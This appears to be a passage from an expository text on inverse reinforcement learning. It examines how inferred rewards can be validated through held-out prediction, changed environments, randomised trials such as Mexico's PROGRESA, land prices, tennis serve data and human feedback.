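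Success in this test does not show that the ship's reward is accurate, because an agent that takes a dangerous route through thick ice still passes if it reaches the destination. The test also used the same map and movement rules as the fit. Reaching the destination is still a sensible minimum requirement, because if well-trained agents keep failing to arrive, the reward is missing something important.

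Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting single moves and reproducing whole episodes. The participants crossed successfully in 52% of the held-out pedestrian episodes. When the models fitted to their behaviour played the game, AIRL succeeded 27 percentage points more often than the participants and the new method 8 points more often. Behavioural cloning, the best predictor of single moves, succeeded 14 points less often.

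Held-out prediction was more useful for the shipping study's main question, whether ships have hidden preferences of their own. The two neural-network models in the table used the same type of reward, training procedure and budget, and differed only in whether they had a hidden variable for each ship. Adding the variable made predictions worse. The variable influenced the inferred reward, but it largely encoded facts about the ships that the model already had.

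This comparison supports the claim that the hidden variable does not help predict the routes of unfamiliar ships. Captains may still want different things, because ships differed most in their speed, which the model left out, and two captains can follow the same route for different reasons.

### When prediction is the purpose

For a navigation app, predicting the route people will drive is close to the model's purpose. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* addresses a problem with hundreds of millions of states and recorded trips. According to Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, the final model raised the share of travelled routes that exactly match the suggested route by 16% to 24%. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise a share of 40% to 48%.

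This is strong evidence that the suggested routes became more like the ones people take, which is a good reason to use the model to recommend routes in ordinary conditions. But a closer match is not always a better recommendation. If most drivers overlook a quick back road, a model can improve its match rate by not suggesting it.

The match rate is much weaker evidence of what travellers value. Barnes and colleagues introduce inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn people's latent preferences, but a reward with 360 million parameters could easily have the same kind of ambiguity as the example of the commuter and the tolled road. A road segment might have a low reward because a locked gate is missing from the map or because drivers find the street unpleasant. The app should probably avoid the segment in both cases, but drivers dislike the street itself only in the second.

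The planning horizon adds to the ambiguity because an error in the planner can offset an error in the reward. The ten-step horizon's good score therefore does not show that the reward fitted with it is closer to what drivers value.

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an audit of companion chatbots, the main claim also fits the data closely. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress with no external cause, and the chatbots' replies into seven categories, such as advice or a follow-up question. They then used the soft model to infer a reward for each of the 35 combinations of state and reply category.

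The main validation was to check whether the fitted policy's most probable reply in each state was also the most frequent one in the data. The two replies matched in all five states for GPT-4.1, four for Replika and three for Character.AI. Two of the three mismatches were in the rarest state, in which users express beliefs about the world.

This test is easier than held-out prediction because it compares the model with the conversations used to fit it. If the model can set a separate reward for every state and reply, the logarithm reward would pass the test for any chatbot, so a match shows only that the fit worked.

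Chu and colleagues also ran a held-out test, in which smoothed frequencies predicted replies about as well as the inferred policy, within roughly 0.02 in log loss per turn. The inferred policy had an advantage where data were scarce, beating smoothed frequencies by 1.12 per turn in one state with only 32 training turns. A model that also used the chatbot's previous reply beat the inferred policy for all three chatbots, by 0.20 to 0.50 in log loss, so the five states leave out much of what determines the next reply.

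Testing on held-out conversations also cannot reveal errors in the labels, because the same language model labelled all the data. That model identified only about a third of the replies that human annotators classed as setting a boundary, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere. A policy fitted to these labels will predict them well but still understate how often the chatbots respond in these ways.

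The audit's main findings are about how the chatbots reply, so they do not depend on the inferred reward being accurate. For example, when users expressed distress with no external cause, GPT-4.1 offered advice 25 and 30 percentage points more often than the other two chatbots. Its rate of follow-up questions in response to such distress fell by about 8 points per week over four weeks. Chu and colleagues say their estimates support claims about how the systems respond, not why.

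Any explanation of why the chatbot chooses its replies would depend on the inferred rewards, which rest on assumptions that the reply frequencies do not test. One assumption is that a user's next state depends only on the current state and the chatbot's reply. If users also react to what the chatbot said ten turns earlier, the estimated transition probabilities will be wrong. Errors in the 35 inferred rewards can then compensate for the wrong probabilities, leaving the predicted replies almost the same.

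## Tests on behaviour after the circumstances change

All of these studies tested the models' predictions of behaviour under the same rules that produced the training data. A harder test is to change the rules and predict what the demonstrator will do next. Explanations that made the same predictions before can then make different ones, as they did when someone locked the door in the two-room example.

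Not every change has this effect. The walker sets out on a three-segment trail 88% of the time when going home has a reward of 1. The walker could be planning the whole trail and valuing each segment at 1, or planning two segments ahead and valuing each at 1.5.

| Change | Plans the whole trail | Plans two segments ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| Going home pays 2 | 73% | 73% |
| The trail has two segments | 73% | 88% |
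| The trail has six segments | 99% | 88% |

Paying the walker more to go home changes the behaviour a lot, but both explanations correctly predict the new rate, so this test does not show which one is right. A test that changes the length of the trail does distinguish between them.

A change of rules also tests whether inferring a reward was worthwhile. Cao and colleagues quote the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes. A model that only summarises past decisions can therefore fail when a government needs to predict how people will respond to a new policy.

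### Which changes identify the reward

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the demonstrator follows the soft model and has the same reward in both. The environments may differ in dynamics, discount factor or both.

The proof extends the earlier one about shaping. In one environment, any two rewards that fit the behaviour differ by $w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s')$, where $w$ is the difference between the state values they imply. In the other environment, with discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and dynamics $\tilde p$, the same two rewards differ by a similar expression with some other function $\tilde w$. The difference between the rewards cannot depend on where the analyst observes the demonstrator, so for every state and action

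$$w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\sum_{s'} \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

If this forces $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant, the two rewards differ only by a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments value-distinguishing. The condition usually holds when the actions have effects that vary enough, because there are $S \times A$ equations and only $2S$ unknowns.

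"Sufficiently" can be a strong condition. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions and the council redirects a single turn to a different junction. If the discount factor is unchanged, any $w$ that gives the turn's old and new destinations the same value still satisfies the equations, with $\tilde w = w$. Data from after the change therefore reduce the number of undetermined values, not counting the constant, from 999 to no fewer than 998.

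Changing the discount factor affects all the equations, and in the two-room example any two different discount factors would identify the reward. The analyst has to know both factors, though, and has to find demonstrators who differ in patience but want exactly the same things.

Even when the reward is identified in theory, it may be hard to estimate from data. Cao and colleagues note that the equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies do not become large errors in the reward. If the door between the two rooms stuck only once in every hundred pushes, the true reward would predict that the demonstrator pushes it 60.3% of the time, and the shaped reward would predict 60.9%. An analyst would need thousands of recorded choices to distinguish the two rewards.

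Observations from several environments can be enough to plan well in a new one, even when part of the reward remains unknown. Rolland, Viano and colleagues gave conditions for this in 2022.

### Choosing what to observe

A researcher who can set up the environments can choose the ones that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for choosing them. For each available environment, the method estimates how much the demonstrator's choices would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. Shaping directions score zero because no amount of data from that environment can reveal them. The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information.

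After $n$ rounds with $m$ recordings in each, the value lost by planning with the inferred reward in an environment $P$ is, leaving out constants and logarithms, at most about

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the available environments can reveal, $d_\star$ is a related number that allows for noise, and $B$ is an upper bound on the size of the reward's parameters. $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals. It is zero for the available environments, so the loss there shrinks towards zero as recordings accumulate. But it may be positive for a new environment, and more recordings from the old ones will not reduce it.

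The researchers tested the method on simulated demonstrators in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 recordings, then computed its worst loss over 1,000 environments that were not used in training. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100. In one test the ten training environments were all about equally different from one another, and in the other some were much more alike than others.

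| Method | Equally different | Unequally different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after cycling through all | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the value of held-out prediction. When the data came from a single environment, inferring a reward gave worse results in new environments than copying the demonstrator's actions. Inferring a reward did better only when the data came from several environments. Actively choosing the environments helped most when some of them were nearly redundant.

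In a second experiment, the method could choose among 100 random mazes with rewards in three goal squares. Choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 recordings as taking them in turn did with 100. The method often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. If the demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, this shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding, which rules out many shaped rewards. The theoretical guarantee requires an initial cycle through all the environments, but the method did better without it, so the guarantee does not fully explain the results.

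The guarantee assumes the soft model, a known noise scale and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The earlier result for imperfect demonstrators requires that a single reward, close to the true one, fit their behaviour in every environment. This condition can hold when the noise scale is wrong, since a noisier demonstrator behaves like one with a proportionally smaller reward. It fails for the walker who plans two segments ahead. An analyst who assumes full planning would infer 1.5 per segment from a two-segment trail, 1 from a three-segment trail and 0.5 from a six-segment trail, so no single reward fits all three. By comparing the trails, the analyst would at least notice that something was wrong, which would be impossible with data from only one.

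Other people can be part of the environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader, such as a ranger, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, such as a poacher, who responds to it. The follower's choices depend only on average payoffs under the leader's strategy. Suppose the ranger spends half the days in the north and the poacher gains nothing in the south. A poacher who gains 4 in the north on unguarded days and loses 2 on guarded ones averages 1 there. So does a poacher who gains 1 there whether or not it is guarded. With a noise scale of 1, both go north 73% of the time. If the ranger patrolled the north every day, the first poacher would go there 12% of the time and the second would still go 73% of the time.

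Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed strategy can guarantee the leader a good plan. Their method varies the leader's strategy to learn more about the follower. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general.

### A randomised trial in Mexico

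Economists have tested inferred rewards against how people behaved after real policy changes. The strongest tests use randomised trials, because randomisation makes the people who face the new policy comparable to those who do not. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) used the trial of PROGRESA, a programme that pays poor families whose children attend school regularly. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to families in villages without the programme, and to families in the other villages before payments began, then forecast the programme's effects. An earlier working paper, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003), gives detailed figures.

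The trial covered 506 rural villages, 320 of which received the programme from autumn 1998. Payments started in the third year of school and rose with each further year. On average, the programme gave families about a quarter of their income.

In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to try for another child and whether each existing child will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. The couple values consumption, having children, the children's schooling and having them at home. Each couple belongs to one of three types, which differ in preferences and earnings and which the researchers cannot observe directly.

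None of the families in the fitting data had ever received money for sending a child to school, so Todd and Wolpin inferred the effect of a payment from children's wages. A child at school gives up a wage, and wages vary with age, sex and distance from a city. How attendance responds to the wage indicates how it would respond to a subsidy.

The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes for children aged 12 to 15 in landless families, the group used for the model. The trial allows three estimates of the effect: the gap between subsidised and other villages in 1998, the change in the subsidised villages since 1997, and the change in that gap since 1997.

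| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, forecast | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, actual | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Effect measured in the trial (percentage points) | 7.9, 11.5, 10.3 | 3.8, 6.8, 3.1 |
| Forecast with subsidy minus actual attendance without it | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Forecast with subsidy minus forecast without it | 10.9 to 11.7 | 10.7 to 12.1 |

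The attendance forecasts were within a percentage point of the actual rates for both sexes, which is impressive for a policy none of these families had experienced. Wolpin and Todd conclude that the predicted effects track the experimental ones.

For boys, however, the forecast effect was about two to three times the measured one. The attendance forecast was still accurate because the model also underestimated how many boys would attend without a subsidy, which offset the overestimated effect. It predicted 68.8% attendance in the control villages in 1998, and the actual figure was 72.5%. The two errors also offset each other for girls, to a lesser degree. The model predicted that 61.8% of girls would attend without the subsidy, and 66.5% did. Todd and Wolpin's main comparison, in the fourth row of the table, subtracts actual attendance from the forecast, so it mixes the two errors. The last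 row uses the model's own prediction of attendance without the subsidy, so it isolates the effect the model implies.

The forecasts were also worse for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. The model predicted attendance of 58.7% for girls and 66.7% for boys, against actual rates of 51.5% and 58.3%.

The trial could not measure these effects very precisely. With about 200 children of each sex in each group, sampling error alone gives the 1998 gap a standard error of more than 4 points. The girls' result is therefore compatible with effects well below or above the forecast, and the boys' shortfall could be partly due to chance. Todd and Wolpin report that in the full sample, which includes families with land, the effects were about as large for boys as for girls.

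Todd and Wolpin's fitted utility is close to linear in consumption, so a subsidy adds a roughly known amount to the payoff for attending school. Under the rule for which counterfactuals survive, all shaped versions of a reward give the same forecast for a change like this. The trial was therefore a good test of how families trade schooling against money, but it gave little evidence about whether Todd and Wolpin had found the right reward among those that shaping makes equivalent.

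A rival model of the same programme, by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, supports this reading. It assumes that families decide separately for each child, in that child's own interest, and leaves out decisions about having children. *The Best of Both Worlds*, a later survey by Todd and Wolpin (2023), describes the two models' findings as surprisingly similar given how much the models differ. Both imply that moving the subsidy from primary to secondary school would raise attendance among older children at no extra cost, and their forecasts for doubling the subsidy are also close. This agreement is reassuring for a government choosing a subsidy, but it also means that accurate forecasts of a subsidy's effects give little reason to prefer one account of what parents want over the other.

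### Whether to hold back the treated group

Todd and Wolpin could have estimated the response to money more precisely by using the subsidised families to fit the model, as Attanasio and colleagues did. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016), whose argument the 2023 survey summarises, ask when it makes sense to leave such data out of the fit.

From a Bayesian standpoint, holding back a group of observations normally does not help. A Bayesian compares models by their marginal likelihood, the probability each model gives to all the data, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This equals the product of the probabilities the model gives to each observation given the earlier ones, so models that predict well already score higher. Holding back a group leaves less data for estimating the parameters and comparing the models.

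Schorfheide and Wolpin defend holding data back on the grounds that modellers look at the data while they build their models, and cannot tailor those models to data they have not seen. They imagine a policymaker who hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. Modellers who can see all the data have an incentive to adjust their prior assumptions until the marginal likelihood is high, so the policymaker can no longer trust it. If a modeller tries 20 wrong models on the same data and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

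Which consideration matters more depends on how much the modellers search. In Schorfheide and Wolpin's numerical example, the policymaker did best by withholding half the sample and giving the modellers only the treated group or only the control group. This design is better than a random split, which would let the modellers see some of the response to the treatment and adjust their models to match it.

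The defence depends on the modellers having no access to the held-out data. Researchers including Todd had circulated estimates of PROGRESA's effects by 2000, before this model existed. The hold-out in Mexico therefore relied on the modellers' restraint, whereas Schorfheide and Wolpin's policymaker withholds the data from the modellers.

It is sometimes better to fit the model to the treatment group and test it on the control group. Some people who qualify for welfare do not claim it, perhaps because they find it shameful. Researchers cannot estimate how strong this feeling is from people who have never been offered welfare, so a model fitted to them will forecast too many claims. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan faced a similar choice with a trial in India that paid teachers according to the days they attended and used cameras to check. They fitted their model to the teachers in the scheme and accurately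 forecast the attendance of those outside it. Two versions of the model did about equally well on this test, so it did not narrow the possible explanations to one.

### How far a passed test reaches

Reasonable models can fail these tests. Angelucci and Attanasio used a standard model of household spending to forecast how PROGRESA's payments would affect food purchases in Mexican towns. The model predicted that families would spend a smaller share of their budget on food, as households usually do when they get richer, but the share rose. Angelucci and Attanasio suspect it rose because the programme gave the money to women, which changed who decided what to buy. In households headed by single women, where the payments could not shift decisions from one partner to the other, the model's estimates stayed stable.

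If they are right, the programme changed the decision model as well as the budget. Forecasts from an inferred reward assume that people will keep deciding in the same way, but a new policy can change who decides, how carefully they think, and what they know. A walker who plans two segments ahead on a familiar trail may study the map before trying a new trail.

Forecast accuracy can also depend on the place. Lise, Seitz and Smith fitted a model of job search to the control group of a Canadian trial that topped up the earnings of welfare recipients who found full-time work. The model accurately forecast how many recipients would move into work in British Columbia but forecast too many in New Brunswick.

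Todd and Wolpin use their fitted model to forecast the effects of policies that differ to varying degrees from the one the trial tested. Doubling or halving the subsidy is close to the original policy. A single payment of 30,000 pesos for finishing the ninth year of school is further from it, because the effect depends much more on how families weigh money they will receive years later. A national programme could also withdraw enough children from work to raise the wages of those still working. Todd and Wolpin calculate that if children's wages rose by 25%, the gain in schooling would fall to 85% of the original forecast for girls and 69% for boys. A trial in selected villages cannot show whether wages would rise that much.

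More tests of different kinds narrow the set of possible rewards only if the analyst limits how the decision model may vary. Without such limits, every reward remains possible after any number of tests, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows.

### What observed behaviour can rule out elsewhere

An analyst who cannot run a test in the new setting can still ask which behaviour the existing data rule out. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, answer this question for an AI system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility under its own model of the world. Their main results assume that the observer can see the utility the system obtains and that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment. The observer does not know what the system believes about other environments.

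In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with good blood pressure, so the system could believe that all of them would do well on a treatment, or none. Its expected success rate in the new setting is between 40% and 100% for treatment 1, and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, and the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose, even with unlimited training data and a known utility.

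The answer changes if the new setting is more like the old one. If 90% of the training patients had good blood pressure and responded in the same proportions, the ranges would be 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation is exact for changes that fix some variables at known values, meaning that if the bounds do not exclude an action, some world model consistent with the data makes that action the best one.

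Observing the system in several environments tightens the bounds. If the system learns only that something about certain variables will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action. Information about the new setting, such as its patients' characteristics, can help.

Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. In the original example, the worst case for treatment 1 was a disadvantage of 40 points. If the system's beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the worst case is about 55 points. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own measure of success instead of the one the observer sees. If the system's measure agrees with at least 90% of the successes the observer records, the worst case is 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the worst case is 100 points, and the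 system's past behaviour rules out neither treatment.

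## Evidence other than the demonstrator's actions

In the medical example, unlimited training data did not determine the system's next choice. Information about how the system's own measure of success relates to the recorded one narrowed the possible choices. Such information has to come from a source other than the demonstrator's actions, such as a market price, a payoff the analyst already knows, an answer to a question, or inspection of the inferred reward.

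### The price of a field

Behaviour leaves one number undetermined in each state, the long-run value $V(s)$. If people buy and sell the thing the state describes, its price may supply that number. Kalouptsidi and colleagues tried this with American farmland, in the same study as their calculation about firms.

Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or uses the land for something else, such as pasture. The payoff depends on crop returns and on how long the field has been out of crops. The researchers combined annual land-use data with land-sale records, covering 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and 132 counties from 2008. Owners who had planted crops one year did so again the next about 85% of the time. After two years without crops, only 1.6% went back to planting them.

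In an earlier model, Scott assumed that, apart from observable returns, leaving a field unplanted has a payoff of zero regardless of the field's history. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the payoffs twice, using this assumption in one estimate and resale prices instead in the other. When prices supply $V$, Cao and colleagues' formula for compatible rewards gives every payoff directly.

The table shows the average payoffs in dollars per acre, leaving out crop returns.

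| Choice and history of the field | Assuming zero for not planting | Using resale prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, in crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant, one year out of crops | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant, two or more years out | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Don't plant, in crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
| Don't plant, one year out of crops | 0 | 470 |
| Don't plant, two or more years out | 0 | −455 |

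A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the last three payoffs are all zero. Under the old assumption, leaving a field fallow for a year raises the cost of planting it by $1,862 an acre. With resale prices, a fallow year lowers the cost by $110, which makes more sense because the soil has had time to recover.

Shaping the second column with a discount factor of 0.95 and potentials of −$10,139, −$8,168 and −$9,092 for the three histories gives the first column to within about a dollar. Planting records therefore cannot be evidence for one column over the other, but prices can, because shaping changes the value of a field.

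Both sets of payoffs give the same forecast of how cropland responds to higher crop returns. In the long run, cropland grows by about 0.57% for each 1% rise in returns. The forecasts agree because higher returns add a known amount to the payoff for planting.

With a fertiliser tax, the old model forecasts 32% more cropland, and the model with resale prices forecasts 16% less. Land needs less fertiliser after a fallow year, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues represent the tax by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of a fallow year. In the model with resale prices, the average benefit is $110, so the tax adds $11 to the cost. Under the old assumption, the benefit is −$1,862, so the same rule lowers the cost by $186 and the tax becomes a subsidy. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the paper's explanation and forecasts match this version.)

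An $11 change is small compared with the noise scale of $734, so a fall of 16% is surprising. The direction also depends on the difference between two imprecise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the cost of planting after one fallow year runs from $284 to $4,020. The evidence against the old assumption is stronger than the evidence for the forecast that replaces it.

Using prices this way assumes a market with many similar buyers, in which a field sells for what it is worth to its owner. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that the fields sold looked much like other fields, and found no sign that land use changed after a sale. An error that adds the same amount to every price is harmless, because it only adds a constant to every payoff. But if buyers pay an extra $1,000 an acre for long-idle fields because they hope to build houses there, the inferred payoff for planting such a field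 will be $1,000 too high.

### Readers who can leave

Someone reading a serialised novel may continue because they enjoy the next episode or because they expect to enjoy a later one. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) tried to separate these motives using 15 months of reading and payment data from a fiction platform. They used a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which normally cannot separate the reward from shaping when the reward depends on the action. Rawat and Rust explain that Lee and colleagues solved this by setting both the payoff for leaving the story and the value of the final state it leads to at 0.

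How often readers leave then determines how much they value being in the story:

$$V(s) = -\sigma \log \pi(\text{leave} \mid s)$$

For example, suppose 5% of readers quit before one episode and 2% quit before the next. With a noise scale of 1, the values at these two points are 3.00 and 3.91. If the discount factor is 0.9, the payoff from reading the first episode is $\log 0.95 + 3.00 - 0.9 \times 3.91 = -0.58$. This is negative, so readers read the first episode only to reach the next one.

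This calculation is correct only if leaving is worth the same everywhere. If the app advertises an attractive rival series just before the second episode, leaving there might be worth 1. The value at that point would then be 4.91, and the payoff from reading the first episode would be −1.48. Leaving is an anchor action, so held-out reading records would not expose the mistake. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that any value for the anchor action will do if the aim is just to find some reward that fits. To learn what readers enjoy, the analyst needs the correct value, which depends on what else readers could be doing.

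Lee and colleagues found two main groups of readers, one that pays to continue and one that waits for free access. They forecast that the platform would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. If the model correctly measures how readers weigh money, a price change alters one payoff by a known amount, so this forecast should depend little on the assumed value of leaving. That assumption matters more for forecasts about changing how long readers must wait, because such a change alters the dynamics.

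The documentation for econirl's *AIRL-Het*, a software version of the method, reports a test on simulated readers with known rewards. The largest loss from planning with the inferred rewards was 0.015 after a change in payoffs and 0.119 after a change in the dynamics. The method therefore transfers less well to new dynamics than to new payoffs, even in a favourable setting. A simulation that gives leaving a payoff of zero cannot show how large the errors would be for real readers who gain something by leaving.

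### A known reward and unknown beliefs

In tennis, the analyst can assume the reward and infer the server's beliefs instead. One player serves throughout a game, which ends when somebody has won at least four points and leads by two. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, 2024) assumed that the server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred the server's beliefs from the direction of each serve.

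Suppose serving to the left wins 66% of points and serving to the right wins 62%, but a player usually serves to the right. An analyst who assumes the player has accurate beliefs has to conclude that the player likes serving to the right. If the player only wants to win, the same choices show that the player overestimates how often serving to the right wins.

Anderson and colleagues used point-by-point records of professional matches to estimate how often each kind of serve succeeded. They then fitted three decision models, in which the server thinks ahead to the end of the game, to the end of the point, or only to the result of the current serve. The data usually ruled out the current-serve model, because players choose different directions for first and second serves. The data nearly always ruled out the end-of-game model, because it could explain the serves only if players were far more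 pessimistic than the actual results justified. The end-of-point model usually fitted best. Anderson and colleagues conclude that players serve badly mainly because their beliefs are wrong, and much less because they cannot plan.

This conclusion depends on the results of the rallies. An analyst who saw only the serves could assume the wrong planning horizon and attribute to the server whatever beliefs made the choices look sensible.

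The estimated mistakes are large. Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5% if Nadal chose the best serve directions and Djokovic did not adapt. Anderson and colleagues do not recommend this strategy, because an opponent would eventually learn it, but they also find significant gains from less predictable strategies. They checked that errors in the estimated success rates did not account for the result.

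Such large gains for one of the world's best players could also mean that the assumed reward leaves something out. A player might hold back a good serve in one game to surprise the opponent later in the match, and the model would treat this as a false belief. The underlying facts are also disputed, since a study by Gauriot, Page and Wooders of about 3,000 matches and nearly 500,000 serves supported the older finding that serves in different directions win equally often.

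The direction of a serve is also an imperfect record of what the player was trying to do. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment that compares college players' stated aims with their realised and optimal ones. A stated aim can help distinguish a player who picked a poor target from one who picked a good target and missed.

### What the demonstrator says

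People can rate an outcome, say which of two recorded journeys they prefer, or correct a plan that someone shows them. Such answers can cover situations that the person has never been in. But answering is also a kind of behaviour, so the analyst needs a response model, a rule for how people's answers depend on the reward. For a choice between journeys $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, a common form is the softmax rule again:

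$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{\exp\{U(\tau_1)/\sigma_c\}}{\exp\{U(\tau_1)/\sigma_c\} + \exp\{U(\tau_2)/\sigma_c\}}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the noise in the answers, which may differ from the noise in the person's actions. $U$ is whatever the person judges the journeys by. It could be the total reward during the journey, or also include how well placed the person is at the end.

The two-room example shows how much this matters. The table gives discounted totals for four three-step journeys, all starting in room A. The last column adds the long-run value of the room where each journey ends.

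| Journey | True reward | Shaped reward | True reward plus prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to B, stay, stay | 0.71 | 8.00 | 8.62 |
| Stay, stay, stay | 0 | 0 | 6.76 |
| Stay, stay, move to B | −0.81 | 6.48 | 7.10 |
| Move to B, return to A, stay | −1 | −1 | 5.76 |

Suppose the demonstrator ranks these journeys without error. An analyst can measure how well a reward agrees with the ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If the demonstrator judges by the reward received during the journey, the true reward scores 1, and the shaped reward scores 0.67 because it gets one of the six pairs wrong. The analyst could not have found this mistake from any recording of the demonstrator's behaviour while the door worked.

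But a demonstrator who also considers the final position produces the order in the last column, which matches the shaped reward's order. The shaped reward now scores 1 and the true reward scores 0.67. An analyst with the wrong response model would think this confirmed the wrong reward.

How much comparisons reveal about the reward also depends on which journeys are compared. Shaping changes the total discounted reward for a journey of $T$ steps by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the journey's length, start and destination. If these are the same for every journey, all shaped rewards rank the journeys identically. Asking drivers to compare complete trips to work may therefore reveal less about the reward than asking them to compare short stretches that end in different places, provided the drivers judge only the stretch itself.

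Ratings need further assumptions, because one person may give four stars where another would give three. Ratings also depend on who responds. *Artificial Intelligence Applications to Customer Feedback Research* (2023) lists self-selection, manipulated reviews and herding, in which earlier opinions influence later ones, among the problems with customer feedback. An analyst who treats such ratings as independent reports will be too confident in the result.

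Corrections provide a different kind of evidence because they concern the plan that the inferred reward recommends. In the earlier example of 1,000 new locations that were all worth 0, the planner chose one with an inferred reward of about 3.2. Someone who knows the location can say that it is worthless, and the planner will then propose the one with the next-highest inferred reward. About 23 corrections would remove every location with an inferred reward above 2. Random checks would have to cover nearly the whole list to find them all.

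However, people only correct the plans they see. If the inferred reward assigns no value to an excellent location, the planner will not propose it and nobody will object. The analyst also has to decide how to interpret a correction. A driver who changes one bad turn has shown that the new route is better than the proposed one, but may not have looked for the best route. A method that treats the corrected route as optimal will infer too much from it.

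### Mistakes that actions and answers share

Suppose an analyst estimates how many minutes a driver would give up to avoid a toll, once from the driver's trips and once from an interview. The errors in both estimates have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the errors are independent, averaging the two estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 7.1 minutes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to about 9.7 minutes, so the interview hardly helps.

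The two estimates will agree more closely when their errors are correlated. The standard deviation of the difference between them is 14.1 minutes when the errors are independent and 4.5 minutes when the correlation is 0.9. Close agreement can therefore mean either that both methods are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

The best question to ask depends on the mistake the analyst suspects. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a media platform that can observe only its users' engagement. Because the users have inconsistent preferences, they may spend a long time on the platform and get little out of it. The platform can also make changes that steadily increase engagement until users suddenly quit. An analyst who infers enjoyment from time spent would miss the problem until users quit.

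Asking users for a rating mid-session might not help, because the impulse that keeps them watching could also affect the rating. Asking them the next morning is more likely to reveal regret. They may forget what they enjoyed or give the answer that sounds respectable, but these errors have little to do with why they kept watching.

Waiting until morning to question the demonstrator does not help if they lack the relevant knowledge. A driver who has never heard of a back road will neither use it nor mention it in an interview. Similarly, a tennis player who wrongly believes that a serve works well will probably both use it and recommend it, but the results of the points do not depend on what the player believes.

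### Inspecting the reward

An analyst can also check whether the inferred reward has plausible signs and sizes. A wrong sign can expose a false assumption even when predictions are perfect, as when the analyst who ignored scrap values inferred that a firm was paid 0.5 to enter a market. An implausible size can also expose a false assumption. Kalouptsidi and colleagues did not believe that one fallow year could make planting so much more expensive. This increase disappears in the resale-price estimates, which they count in those estimates' favour.

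They also point out that, even with resale prices, their estimated cost of planting is $3,411 higher after two or more years without crops than after one. That would be hard to believe if the second year alone caused the increase. To judge the estimate, a reader has to know that nearly all the fields in this group have been out of crops for much longer.

Small errors can go unnoticed on inspection and still change a forecast. Suppose we shape the resale-price estimates with a potential of $200 for fields one year out of crops and 0 for the others. Planting after a fallow year then costs $1,319 instead of $1,119. No payoff changes by more than $200, and none of the new numbers looks odd. But a fallow year now makes planting $90 more expensive, so the fertiliser tax again acts as a subsidy in the forecast.

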